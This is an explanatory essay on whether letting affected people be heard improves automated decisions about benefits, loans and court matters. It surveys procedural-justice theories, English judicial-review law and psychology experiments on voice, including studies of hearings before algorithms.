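# Does individual participation improve automated decisions?

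## What it means to take part in an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person made by software rules, a statistical model or a language model, with little or no human judgment in the individual case. Public agencies make such decisions about benefits, lenders about loans, employers about job applicants, and online platforms about account closures. The person affected may know something that should change the result. Participation, or voice, is that person's chance to present facts, reasons or objections to the human or system that decides.

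Software has handled parts of this work for decades, and its share is growing. In March 2026 Michigan's health department told state senators that it had begun using an AI tool to help employees check food-benefit cases line by line before money goes out, according to News From The States' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Two large American programmes, Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes) and SNAP (food benefits), will have stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027. States are giving some of the extra work to AI, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), and even a slightly misreported income can push eligible people out of a programme.

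In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) retells a case publicized by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor applied for federal housing assistance in Arkansas and lost it because an automated background check, which gathered its data from the web, wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Designing participation means making such corrections happen without relying on luck.

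### What a person's input can reach

How a person can take part in an automated decision depends partly on the kind of system. In the simplest kind, programmers translate a written policy into fixed rules, such as income below a certain sum or residence for at least two years. A person can then influence only the values entered in the fields that the rules use. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) describes a state system for deciding who should get a paid caregiver. One field covered foot problems. An assessor visited an applicant and entered that there were none, because the applicant was an amputee. Both of them knew about the amputation, but the software had no place to record it.

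A statistical model instead computes a score from patterns in past cases, as when a lender estimates the chance of default from the repayment histories of earlier borrowers. A person can change the values of the model's variables, but other people's records determine how much each value counts, so a new kind of fact cannot affect the score until enough past cases include it. Barocas and colleagues imagine an insurer that prices a policy by the type and colour of the car. A highly skilled driver with a bright red sports car objects to her quote, but the model has no variable for skill. She could install a device that records how she drives, but the insurer could use the recording only by comparing it with recordings from many other drivers.

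Language models can process free text, so people can give input in their own words, including explanations that no designer foresaw. Axios reports that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini model on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. But a model that can process an explanation may still weigh it wrongly. An agency may also use a language model only to fill in a form, and then run the form through fixed rules that discard whatever did not fit.

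### Timing, control, and what people say

Participation can come before or after the decision. A claimant participates before the decision when she writes on her application that her hours vary from month to month. If the agency refuses her and she replies that it treated her best month as typical, this is contestation, which means participating after a decision to try to change it. Contestation lets her respond to an actual result instead of guessing in advance what will matter, provided that the agency tells her the grounds.

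A second distinction, between decision control and process control, comes from the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who in 1978 proposed a general theory of how to settle disputes. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes decision control as the degree to which the parties can dictate the outcome on their own, and process control as control over the information the decider will rely on, including both the investigation and the presentation of evidence. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, define process control more narrowly, as how far people may present evidence on their own behalf before the decision. A claimant who chooses which payslips and letters from her employer go into the file has some process control. If she can also stop a repayment plan from taking effect by turning it down, she has some decision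 control.

Legal systems combine process control and decision control in different ways. In an adversarial trial, common in the United States and England, the parties gather and present the evidence while the court makes the decision. An inquisitorial court, more typical of continental Europe, holds both kinds of control. In bargaining, the parties hold both. Most automated decisions resemble the inquisitorial model, since the agency picks the data sources, writes the form and decides the result. A right to be heard gives the claimant some process control, but the agency keeps decision control.

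People do seem to value this, though it may sound like a poor trade. In an experiment in *Decision control and process control effect procedural fairness*, researchers placed 119 undergraduates in an apparent conflict with other participants. The students judged a procedure fairer when it gave the disputants more process control, whether or not the decision was binding. The dispute was staged and the opponent was another person, so the result applies only by analogy to a refusal letter from an agency's computer.

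People who take part in a decision offer roughly two kinds of input, facts and reasons. A fact corrects or adds to the system's information about the case, such as "The second income on my file is my brother's." A reason is an argument that the rule should apply differently or not at all, for example "That payment compensated me for an injury, and a rule about earnings should not count it." Huq declines to separate the two, arguing that in practice people will offer a blend. The amputee's case supports this view. The entry "no foot problems" was literally true, and anyone objecting to it would have had to give both a fact (there is no foot) and a reason (a question about foot problems is really about how much help someone needs).

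The distinction between facts and reasons is still worth keeping. Correcting the record fixes a wrong fact, but only a decider with authority to read the rule differently can act on a reason, and sometimes nobody has that authority. Huq points out that the law sets a closed list of relevant facts for many decisions that officials might automate, including benefits eligibility. Correcting an error in a listed fact can then change the result, but anything outside the list cannot, however sympathetic it is.

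### Three kinds of value

Giving people a say in a decision can have three kinds of value. It has outcome value if it makes decisions correct more often. It has acceptance value if being heard makes people trust the institution and comply with it more, whether or not the decision improves. Both are instrumental, though Huq notes that some researchers have challenged the empirical claim behind acceptance value. Intrinsic value is whatever would remain if being heard changed neither the decision nor anyone's behaviour.

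The three often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. To distinguish them, we can imagine a woman in Taylor's position, with a flag on her file, going to three different housing offices.

The first office mails her a list of addresses to tick, without mentioning the flag. Her ticks show that the damaging record belongs to someone else, and the office approves her. She never learns that anyone doubted her, so she trusts the office no more than before, and it would be odd to say that anyone had listened to her. The procedure has only outcome value, because all it did was make the decision correct.

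At the second office a courteous clerk listens for half an hour, thanks her, and files the notes where nobody who decides will ever open them. The mistaken refusal stands. She goes home calmer and answers the office's next letter promptly. The office has gained acceptance value with no outcome value, and since the hearing was a sham, few defenders of intrinsic value would find any in it. (The gain also lasts only until she finds out.)

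For the third office, suppose that the flag was correct. An official with full power to reverse the refusal listens to everything she has to say, considers it, and explains why the refusal must stand. She leaves as angry as she came and ignores the office's letters from then on, so the hearing improved neither the decision nor her conduct. Someone who thinks the office would still have wronged her by refusing her without a hearing believes that being heard has intrinsic value.

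A designer who has not chosen among these values will have trouble judging the result. For example, people would rate the second office highly in a satisfaction survey, but the survey would not measure its errors.

### Whether there is a right answer

Outcome value applies only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect, and some decisions can't be either. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1971/1999) uses this distinction to classify procedures.

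Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is cutting a cake, assuming that equal slices are fair. If the person who cuts must take the last piece, he will cut equally to get the largest share he can. Perfect procedural justice has a standard for the right result that does not depend on the procedure, and a procedure sure to reach it. Imperfect procedural justice has such a standard but no sure procedure. His example is a criminal trial, which should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but will sometimes fail to do so even when everyone follows the rules with care. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, any resulting distribution of money is fair because a fair procedure produced it.

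Most eligibility decisions are cases of imperfect procedural justice, in which a correct answer exists but no procedure always finds it. A claimant's income was either below the limit or not, and she had either lived in the state long enough or not, whatever the software decides. Even a procedure that came close to perfect accuracy would take more time and money than anyone would want to spend. Solum (2004) observes in *Procedural Justice* that a perfectly accurate system would be monstrously unfair if it required each party to spend a lifetime on fact-finding. Since some errors will remain, the practical question is how many of them participation can remove, how many new ones it introduces, and how much time and money it takes.

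Allocating discretionary places is different because there is no single right answer. A university choosing among qualified applicants may care about academic promise, leadership, need, and what each student would add to campus life. Two honest committees could admit different classes, and nobody could show that either had made a mistake. Automation can make this harder to see. If the university trains a model to predict grades and admits the top scorers, each prediction can turn out right or wrong, but the decision to select for grades can't be right or wrong in the same way.

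In Rawls's pure procedural justice, an allocation of places is fair only if the procedure is fair and someone actually carries it out. A casino cannot justify taking a gambler's money by saying that he might well have lost it in a fair game. By the same logic, if a hearing is part of the fair procedure for awarding a place, skipping it makes the award unfair even when nobody can show that the hearing would have changed the result. Facts also matter, because a mistyped exam score is an error in any admissions system.

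### An invented agency, and the steps to a better decision

A hypothetical benefits agency uses an automated system to decide 10,000 claims a year, approving 8,000 and denying 2,000. Of the denials, 1,600 are correct and 400 are wrong denials, meaning the claimants qualified. The approvals include an unspecified number of wrong grants to people who did not qualify.

The 400 errors amount to 4 percent of all the agency's claims, which might pass for good performance. But for a person who knows only that their claim was refused, the chance that the refusal is wrong is one in five. A real agency would not know how many of its denials were wrong, because it would not have issued a denial it could tell was wrong.

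For one of the 400 to get the right decision through her own input, several things have to happen. If any of them doesn't, the denial stays in place.

1. She learns that the agency has refused her, and enough about the grounds to know what to answer.
2. She holds a fact or a reason that bears on those grounds and that the system lacks. Some wrong denials come from a programming error that no claimant could know about.
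3. She comes forward in time. Huq thinks it more plausible that wealth, knowledge and social class predict who appeals than that all and only the people with a good case do.
4. The agency gets the information from her in a form that the decider can use. This is elicitation, and a form with the wrong fields fails at it.
5. The decider can tell her true account from a false one. Some of the 1,600 people whom the agency correctly refused will contest too, some of them dishonestly, and each one who succeeds turns a correct denial into a wrong grant.
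6. The decider has the power to change the result, and uses it. In human review, that decider is a person with both the authority and the information to do so.
7. The agency pays her and corrects the underlying record. Otherwise the same error can return at her next eligibility check.

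## Deciding what participation is for: five accounts of fair procedure

The invented benefits agency has a reason to hear the people it refuses, because it cannot tell its 1,600 correct denials from its 400 wrong ones. But sometimes an agency is almost certain that a denial is correct. Suppose a woman applies for a pension with a minimum age of 65. She is 50, says so on the form, and encloses her birth certificate. Does the agency owe her a hearing before it refuses her?

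The hearing can be simple. Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott explain in *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory* (2021) that common-law courts may insist on an oral hearing with a lawyer in a criminal trial but accept written submissions when an agency declines to renew a licence. For the 50-year-old, a hearing might mean a letter that somebody reads and answers. Philosophers and lawyers have produced at least five accounts of fair procedure, and they disagree about whether she has a claim even to that.

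### Counting the cost of errors

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wanted procedure to apply the law correctly with as little delay, expense and vexation as possible. He rejected the idea that a result is fair just because everyone followed the rules. Solum recounts that Bentham mocked this idea as a gambling maxim that did not belong in court.

Richard Posner, an American judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, gave this welfare account a simple form in 1973. Legal procedures have two kinds of cost. Error costs are the harm that mistaken decisions do to society. If courts wrongly clear careless people of negligence, for example, others have less reason to take care and more accidents happen. Direct costs are the time and money the procedure uses. The best procedure has the lowest sum of the two, so a safeguard that costs a dollar and prevents 99 cents' worth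 of error is a waste.

Suppose the invented agency could give all 2,000 refused claimants a short hearing at $100 each, and that the hearings would correct 100 of the 400 wrong denials without creating any wrong grants. The hearings would cost $200,000, or $2,000 per corrected error. On Posner's account, the agency should hold them only if a wrong denial costs society more than $2,000, for example in evictions and emergency medical care.

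A hearing for the 50-year-old would cost $100 and correct no errors, so the welfare account can support it only if it does some other good. Solum writes the utility of a procedure as U = S + A + B − C, where S is the satisfaction people get from taking part, A is the benefit of accurate decisions, B is any other benefit and C is the cost. Since A is zero here, the hearing is worthwhile if S and B together exceed $100. But this treats her satisfaction as just one term in the sum, which would imply that the agency should send a friendly letter instead if the letter produced the same satisfaction for a dollar.

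The main objection concerns people the agency wrongly refuses. A legislature that creates a right to a benefit promises it to everyone who qualifies, including those it would be cheaper not to pay. Meyerson and colleagues argue that it makes no sense for the state to grant the right and then decide on cost alone how well anyone can enforce it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called such a promise an "idle gesture".

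### The injustice of a wrong refusal

Dworkin's account in *A Matter of Principle* (1985) starts by distinguishing two harms. He calls the misery of prison, which the guilty and the innocent both suffer, bare harm. An innocent prisoner also suffers an injustice, which Dworkin calls moral harm. Similarly, two families refused benefits may go equally hungry, but only the one that qualified has suffered a moral harm.

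Dworkin denies that people have a right to the most accurate procedure possible, because we all accept some risk of suffering injustice for the sake of modest gains elsewhere. He defends two weaker rights. The legislature must give moral harm its own weight when it decides how much to spend on accuracy, and it must then apply the chosen procedure consistently. If criminal juries have long had twelve members, the state may not sharply cut the number for today's defendants, even though it could have chosen a different number at the start. By the same reasoning, an agency that has always interviewed people before stopping their benefits would have trouble justifying a switch to software that makes more wrong denials.

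Dworkin's first right works like an extra term in the agency's calculation. Suppose a wrong denial has a social cost of $1,500, so that on Posner's account the hearings are not worth $2,000 per correction. A legislature that values the injustice at another $1,000 should hold them. Dworkin would dislike putting a dollar value on injustice, but a budget needs some figure. A legislature that values the injustice at $300 may decide against the hearings, and Dworkin has no complaint as long as it took the question seriously.

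That latitude is the weak point. Meyerson and colleagues object that Dworkin has replaced a right to correct results with a right to a fair share of the risk of error, and that a very inaccurate procedure can distribute that risk quite evenly. The distribution of errors still matters, however. Solum imagines a procedure that errs in 20 percent of cases, with the errors split evenly between plaintiffs and defendants, and a reform that cuts the errors to 15 percent but puts them all on plaintiffs. Judged by accuracy alone, the reform is an improvement. An agency could do something similar by adopting a fraud filter that prevents many wrong grants but adds a smaller number of wrong denials.

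D. J. Galligan takes the opposite view from Dworkin. He holds that a right to a benefit includes a right to whatever procedures would secure it, and that poverty may excuse a state for falling short but does not make the shortfall just. This view takes rights very seriously, but it implies that every legal system is constantly unjust. Meyerson and colleagues identify a more workable position between the two, which is arguably Rawls's. Under it, procedures must reach an acceptable level of accuracy before the state may trade further accuracy against cost. Designers can test whether a system meets that threshold. An agency in which one refusal in five is wrong, for example, would fail most thresholds that anyone would defend publicly.

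None of this helps the 50-year-old, because the decision about her was not mistaken. Dworkin found it hard to see what moral harm there could be beyond that of a mistaken decision.

Meyerson and colleagues argue against outcome-based accounts on the grounds that even just procedures leave many errors, which makes it implausible that preventing errors is their only point. This inference is weaker than it looks. A smoke alarm that misses one fire in ten still has no purpose other than detecting fires. Anyone who thinks that hearings have a value beyond preventing errors has to say what it is.

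### Consulting a person

On dignity accounts, participation is a way of treating people as persons. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe holds that people have a right to be heard by officials and to learn why officials decided as they did. He writes that being "a person, rather than a thing" means at least being consulted about what is done with you. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, argues that officials may have to decide what to do about a person, a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, but only the person has her own view of how the rule applies to her. T. R. S. Allan likewise ties fair procedure to people's status as autonomous agents, and adds that taking part helps them identify with a decision and accept it.

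On these accounts, the agency owes the 50-year-old a chance to speak. She may say that the age limit is cruel to people who began heavy work at 15. The official need not agree, and may have no power to act on her objection if he does, but he has to consider it and tell her why the answer is no.

Solum regards Jerry Mashaw's work on administrative justice as the best version of this account, and Mashaw acknowledges how much the account relies on intuition. He observes that we distinguish between losing and being treated unfairly. But he concedes that this intuition "may be a delusion", because people are so used to presenting demands for a better result as demands for a fairer process that they may no longer be able to separate the two.

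Solum objects that participation cannot be enough for fairness, because a sham trial is still a sham however long the defendant speaks. He also doubts that dignity matters very much. An indignity resembles bad manners, and it is hard to see why avoiding one should take priority over getting people the benefits they are due. If the agency could spend $200,000 either on a cleaner database that would prevent 300 wrong denials or on hearings that would prevent 100, a strict dignity theorist would have to choose the hearings. This objection rules out dignity as a complete theory of fair procedure, but dignity can still be one reason among several, and Solum allows it a supporting role.

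### Why obey a mistaken decision?

Solum's own account begins after the decision. Suppose the agency's software calculates that a man was overpaid by $3,000 and orders him to pay it back. He knows the figure is wrong, but he has appealed and lost, and he cannot appeal again. The question is why he should pay, apart from fear of what the agency will do to him.

The usual answer is that the law needs final decisions, and Solum explains why. Law is supposed to guide what people do, but people know only some of the relevant facts, general rules are unclear in some cases, and everyone favours their own side. Even people who sincerely want to obey the law will therefore disagree about what it requires. A procedure gives them one answer that they can all act on. This works only if people also comply with some answers they believe are wrong, including some that really are wrong, because otherwise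 each dispute would start again after the judgment.

Accuracy cannot give the man a reason to pay, because the decision in his case was wrong. It also doesn't help him much to hear that the system strikes an efficient balance overall. Solum argues that a legal decision has legitimate authority over someone only if the process guaranteed him a meaningful chance to take part. He needs notice of the case and an opportunity to answer it, and the process must also strike a reasonable balance between accuracy and cost.

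Solum supports this with existing law. If courts cared only about accuracy, they would reopen a case whenever someone could show that the result was wrong, but the rules on final judgments forbid it. If courts simply balanced costs and benefits, the US Supreme Court would have decided *Richards v. Jefferson County* (1996) differently. Alabama's courts had held that a group of taxpayers could not challenge a local tax because other people had already sued over it and lost. The tax's defenders warned that striking it down would be a disaster for the county. The Supreme Court declined to weigh that and held that a judgment cannot bind people who had no opportunity to be heard in the case. Solum adds that a purely utilitarian defence of procedure relies on a moral doctrine that many citizens reject, and so gives them no reason they could accept.

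On this account, a person is owed the opportunity to participate even when it will probably not help, because a decision made without it could be enforced but would lack authority. The opportunity must be real, so a clerk who politely accepts everyone's statements and files them unread provides nothing of value.

The argument has limits when applied to automated decisions. Participation is more convincing as a necessary condition of authority than as a sufficient one, since a man who told the truth and was disbelieved may reasonably feel that the hearing gave him no new reason to pay. The argument also fits an order to repay money or leave a house, which requires someone to act, better than the refusal of a pension, which requires only that the 50-year-old go without. Finally, Solum wrote about civil courts, where a neutral judge decides between two parties. A benefits agency is usually judging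 its own case, which makes the problem of partiality worse.

### Equal standing

Relational accounts, which Meyerson and the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie defend, start from how officials and citizens deal with one another. Psychologists have found that people judge procedures largely by whether officials seem impartial, respectful and willing to consider what people tell them. Meyerson and colleagues want to show that people are right to care about this. They think equality consists partly in people relating to each other as equals. In their view, an official's contempt damages equality in a way a stranger's doesn't, because the official acts for everyone. They conclude that officials have a duty to listen attentively, behave impartially and show goodwill.

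The relational account resembles the dignity account, but where dignity theorists describe someone who reasons and explains herself, relational theorists describe someone who may also be frightened, ill, or used to officials who assume she is lying. Suppose a claimant reads badly and brings her sister to help. An invitation to submit written reasons within 14 days might formally meet a dignity theorist's requirements, but a relational theorist would ask whether the claimant could use it and whether the official let her sister speak.

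Relational accounts also give the clearest answer about hearings that cannot change the decision. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) quotes Meyerson and Mackenzie's definition of voice as authorities' willingness to listen attentively "even when there is no chance of influencing the outcome". On these accounts, the 50-year-old should have her hearing, or at least a reply from someone who has plainly read her letter.

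A message of respect can be false. If only the message mattered, the clerk who never passes on his notes would meet the relational theorist's standard. To exclude him, the theorist has to say that officials must actually treat people as equals, and then explain what that involves apart from appearances. Part of the answer depends on how people are treated compared with others. A rule that denies a hearing to anyone who admits to being under 65 treats all such people alike, and it is hard to find an insult in it. But an agency that gives taxpayers an appointment with an official and sends benefit claimants to a chatbot is telling the claimants that they rank lower, even if the chatbot is excellent.

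### Proofs and reasoned arguments

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller defined adjudication in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) by how the affected person takes part in it. Voters take part in an election by voting, parties to a contract by negotiating, and parties to adjudication by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. Anything that makes this presentation meaningless destroys the adjudication. A judge who decides on a ground that neither side had a chance to address may reach the right result, but on Fuller's view he is no longer adjudicating.

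Fuller's definition describes what adjudication is but not why anyone should want it, so by itself it is neither an intrinsic nor an instrumental account of participation. One reason to want adjudication might be instrumental, that a decider who has to listen to proofs from both sides makes fewer mistakes. But Fuller's wider work suggests more than that. He contrasted law with "managerial direction", in which authority runs only from the manager to the managed. In *Why Fair Procedures Always Make a Difference* (2020), Crummey draws on this contrast to argue that fair procedure treats citizens as participants in the legal order and not merely as its subjects.

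Fuller's distinction between proofs and reasoned arguments matches the one between facts and reasons. Software that applies fixed rules does not take reasons into account, so by Fuller's definition an agency that relies only on such software does not adjudicate, however accurate its decisions are.

His definition also shows that the phrase "a hearing that could not change the result" is ambiguous. The result may be fixed because the decider has stopped listening, or because the evidence is overwhelming, although the decider would still change his mind if he heard a good enough answer. The first kind of hearing is a sham that only a welfare theorist would value, for the satisfaction people report, so the real dispute is about the second kind.

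### The English rule on unfairness that made no difference

English law has a rule for these cases. People who want to challenge a public body's decision can apply for judicial review, in which a High Court judge decides whether the body acted lawfully. Even if the body acted unlawfully, for example by failing to consult the applicant, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 requires the judge to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different had the body behaved properly. Parliament added this rule in 2015, with an exception only for reasons of exceptional public interest. Under the older case law, judges could refuse a remedy only if the same result had been inevitable, and even then they could choose to grant one.

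Ministers said that people were using judicial review to delay perfectly reasonable decisions. When the government consulted on the change, 132 of the 170 respondents opposed it, including the senior judges, and 17 supported it.

Crummey argues that the best available defence of the rule depends on what he calls the narrow instrumental view, which holds that fair procedures matter only because they lead to the right outcomes. On this view, nobody loses anything that matters when an unfair procedure reaches the right outcome. Lord Phillips came close to this view in a 2009 national security case, when he asked why the government should have to disclose its case to someone if disclosure could not affect the result.

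Crummey argues against the narrow view with the example of John, a prisoner who can't read or write well enough to argue for his release on paper. The parole board refuses him an oral hearing and decides his case by flipping a coin, which comes up in his favour, so he goes free. Crummey thinks the board still wronged him, because it denied him his place as a participant in applying the law. His second argument is about what procedures communicate. If a driver runs a red light and hits your car, you want him to acknowledge that he wronged you as well as pay for the damage. Fair procedures similarly show that the state regards its citizens as equals, while a statute that protects unlawful decisions shows that it doesn't.

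The coin is not a clean test because it exposed John to an even chance of a wrong refusal, and someone who cares only about outcomes can object to that risk even if the coin toss gave the right result. Crummey imagines a case without that risk, in which he loses a tennis match to Roger Federer and then learns that Federer's coaches had bribed the umpire. He would have lost anyway, but he still has a complaint. However, a tennis match has no correct winner apart from the one who wins by the rules, whereas a pension claim has a correct answer. Crummey anticipates this objection and replies with a planning application that a stranger secured with a bribe, though it would have succeeded anyway. Most people would feel uneasy about that permission, but it is harder to say whether their unease is about procedure or corruption.

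Someone who values procedures only for their outcomes has two good replies of a different sort, and both are reasons to distrust the statute.

Judges are badly placed to know that a hearing would have made no difference, because the best evidence to the contrary would have come out at that hearing. In a 2019 case, the Home Secretary had refused four migrants permission to settle because of discrepancies in their tax returns. The Court of Appeal held that they had not had an adequate chance to show that the discrepancies were honest errors, and that it could not say it was highly likely that the result would have been the same if they had. In 2017 the High Court said that judges should be sceptical of an official's own speculation on this point. Courts do sometimes uphold a decision despite an error, however. Another 2019 ruling let stand the transfer of three fire authorities to new management,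 although the Home Secretary had applied the wrong legal test in approving it.

Automation makes this kind of speculation more tempting. An agency can rerun its software with a different income or address and show the judge that the result is still a refusal. For a fixed rule and a known input, this is better evidence than an official's guess. But it covers only the inputs that the software accepts, so rerunning it would not have revealed that a claimant recorded as having "no foot problems" was missing a foot.

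The other reply is that giving everyone a hearing may produce better outcomes than looking for cases that don't need one. Solum distinguishes between accuracy in the case at hand and accuracy across all future cases, and the two can conflict. A time limit on lawsuits defeats some good claims, but it pushes people to sue while the evidence is fresh. Similarly, a universal hearing rule wastes time on some hopeless cases but keeps officials from deciding for themselves which cases are hopeless.

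Solum says the general argument for building exceptions into a rule overlooks how legal rules change behaviour. If there were an exception for hopeless cases, an official who knew that a court would excuse a skipped hearing would have less reason to hold one, and people with good claims would have less reason to sue. The judge in a 2015 case, *R (Logan) v Havering*, similarly warned that judicial review would lose its force if a body that broke the law could defeat a claim by declaring afterwards that obeying it would have changed nothing.

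A careful instrumentalist could therefore agree with Crummey about most of section 31(2A). The two would still disagree about the 50-year-old, where the mistake rate is practically zero. Crummey claims only that the rule is unjust as far as it goes, and accepts that savings in time and money might justify it overall. Setting the decision aside may also not be the right remedy for this kind of wrong. If the wrong was that no official listened to her, an apology and a proper answer may help her more than a second refusal.

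### The theories applied to AI in court

Metikoš and van Domselaar apply four of the five accounts, all but Solum's, to software that helps judges, for instance by predicting the outcome of a case or the risk that an offender will reoffend. They ask what sort of explanation a litigant needs to contest the software's output. The explanation could describe how the system works in general or how it treated the litigant's case. It could be faithful to what the system actually computed, or only a plausible approximation, which is often all that engineers can offer for a large, complex model. A court could also insist on a simpler model that people can inspect directly, even if it were less accurate.

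On all four accounts, explanations should be specific, because knowing how a system performs on average doesn't tell a litigant what went wrong in her case, although a welfare theorist would first ask what resources this would take. The accounts differ on whether explanations must be faithful, and surprisingly, those that value participation for its own sake seem to require it least. On the welfare account and on Dworkin's, an unfaithful explanation is close to useless because it can lead the litigant to contest a factor that hardly affected the decision. On the dignity account, a plausible approximation may be enough, since litigants already argue with the reasons a human judge gives without being able to see into the judge's mind. On the relational account, the litigant must above all be able to understand the explanation, which need not be faithful as long as it conveys care, neutrality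 and respect.

Metikoš and van Domselaar consider this a serious danger and call it procedural fetishism. A court could give someone a warm, readable explanation of a profiling tool, assure him that the tool is unbiased, and keep using it even though it discriminates.

The result may count too heavily against the dignity account. Tribe's right to learn why is most naturally a right to the real reason. Someone given an invented reason has been managed, which is what dignity theorists object to. The comparison with human judges is also imperfect. A judge who gives reasons usually commits himself to them and can be overturned on appeal if they are bad, but an approximate explanation generated after the decision does not bind the software.

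Their own proposal is a revised relational account. They want specific, faithful explanations from models that people can interpret, and they accept that this may sometimes reduce accuracy. They also want courts to help litigants who lack the time, money or knowledge to use an explanation. The proposal is a hybrid, since its demand for faithfulness comes from the outcome-based accounts, while its relational part identifies who will need help. They suggest that litigants with proper support could make up for the lost accuracy by catching errors, but they offer no measurements to support this empirical claim. It is most plausible for repeated errors, because the same software handles many cases and everyone may benefit when one litigant finds a fault.

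### What would satisfy each account

The table applies the five accounts to an agency that uses software to decide claims. Most of these theorists did not have software in mind, so the last column is inferred from what their accounts require.

| Account | What it requires | What would satisfy it | Could a machine do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare (Bentham, Posner) | The lowest sum of error costs and process costs | Any way of taking input that prevents more harm than it costs, counting gains in trust | Yes, if it lowers the total |
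| Dworkin | Special weight for the injustice of wrongly denying a right, and consistent procedure | A spending decision that gives wrong denials that weight, and the same procedure for everyone | Yes, once a legislature has set the weight |
| Dignity (Tribe, Mashaw, Waldron, Allan) | Consulting the person and telling her why, even when the result is clear | A decider who considers what she says and gives her the real reasons | Disputed. A language model can answer an argument, but it may not count as consulting her if it does not understand her |
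| Participatory legitimacy (Solum) | Notice, a meaningful chance to be heard, and a reasonable balance of accuracy and cost | A real opportunity to answer the case before the decision becomes final | Possibly. None of the conditions mentions a human, but the machine must be able to change the result |
| Relational (Meyerson and colleagues) | Treatment as an equal by officials who are impartial, respectful and attentive | Attentive listening, and help for people who struggle to take part | Hardest. A machine can help people state their case, but using it to keep them away from officials may signal low standing |

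## What affected people themselves value in being heard

Psychologists have spent half a century asking people which procedures they find fair, and their experiments are the main evidence on acceptance value. The experiments measure how fair people rate a procedure, or which of two procedures they would choose. They do not measure whether the decisions were correct, and usually they could not, because the researchers wrote the refusals themselves. So if people prefer a procedure with a hearing, it doesn't follow that hearings catch errors. Nor does it follow that an agency owes anyone a hearing, since people can want things they have no claim to.

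The experiments can help answer the narrower question of why people want to be heard. Their motive is instrumental if they want a hearing because it may get them a better result, and non-instrumental if they want it for another reason, such as the respect it shows. Asking people which motive they have is unreliable because, as Mashaw feared, they may not be able to tell the two apart. Researchers therefore test for motives indirectly. They let people speak when it is too late to affect the decision, look at which beliefs about the decider accompany high fairness ratings, or vary how often the decider makes mistakes to see whether people want a remedy more when mistakes are more frequent.

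### Control or standing

The first explanation of why people value being heard was instrumental. According to Diamond and Zeisel's *Book Review*, Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book reported laboratory experiments that compared adversarial with inquisitorial trials. Thibaut and Walker's control theory holds that people want a good outcome, and that once someone else has the power to decide, the best way left to get one is to control what that person hears.

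The psychologists E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation in 1988, the group-value model. They argued that people care about their standing in the groups they belong to and judge it by how the group's authorities treat them. A claimant would take an official's listening as a sign that the group values her.

The two theories make opposite predictions about voice that comes too late to change the decision. If the benefits agency invites the claimant to comment only after its refusal is final, control theory implies that the invitation is worthless to her. The group-value model implies that it should still make the procedure seem fairer, as long as the official appears to be listening sincerely.

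Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, tested whether people value being heard even when it can't change the decision. An experimenter set each of 179 students a performance goal for a task. Some students could give their opinion before he set the goal, some only after he had fixed it, and the rest not at all. The students judged the procedure fairest when they could speak beforehand, as predicted by control theory, which holds that people value a say because it lets them influence the outcome. But they also thought it fairer to speak too late than not to speak at all, and control theory can't explain that if the students understood that nothing they said would change the goal.

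The students may not have fully understood that speaking late gave them no control, and may still have felt that they had some. Part of their apparent preference for being heard could therefore come from a false sense of influence. To check this, the researchers asked the students how much control they felt they had. Perceived control statistically explained some of the effect of voice on fairness, but not all of it. The unexplained part is the evidence for the group-value model. It is probably somewhat overestimated, because a rating scale measures feelings of control imperfectly and any effect it misses is counted as unexplained.

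Letting people speak without giving them influence can also backfire. Robert Folger's *Distributive and Procedural Justice* (1977) found that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. But two years later, he and his colleagues reported that people who had a say and still received an unfair outcome could end up more dissatisfied than people who had no say, particularly once they learned that others also thought the outcome unfair. Psychologists call this the frustration effect.

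Both theories can explain the frustration effect. The speaker has discovered either that she had no influence, as control theory would have it, or that the listening was an insulting pretence, as the group-value model would. The effect therefore does little to settle which theory is right, but it is a warning against imitating the housing office whose clerk listens kindly and files his notes unread. A large agency would struggle to hide such a practice, because claimants compare letters and journalists ask how many appeals succeed. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword. Research since the 1970s has found that citizens care enormously about the process behind a decision, and an institution can exploit this by improving the process while leaving the decisions as bad as they were.

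### A hearing before a machine

The authority in all of these experiments was human, and the group-value model seems to require one. Software cannot hold people in esteem, so if people want standing from a hearing, a hearing before a machine should be worth very little to them.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments. In the first, 1,710 Americans read about John Smith, who seeks a $2,500 refund for a camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and always loses. The versions differed in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. At the algorithm's hearing, John speaks to a computer that transcribes his words, and the algorithm assesses his credibility and emotions. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

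On average, participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points less fair than the human. A hearing added about 0.3 points, and so did reasoning that an outsider could follow. The second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 participants. The gap between human and algorithm was 0.58 points, and a hearing and intelligible reasoning again added about 0.3 each. Participants therefore rated an algorithm with both about as fair as a human judge with neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. An agency whose officials currently decide without a hearing and give cryptic reasons could take this approach, though it could also improve its human procedure.

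People seem to value a hearing before an algorithm, though perhaps less than one before a human judge. In the first experiment, a hearing added 0.47 points for the human judge and 0.13 for the algorithm. In the second, it added 0.36 and 0.23, and the difference was not statistically significant.

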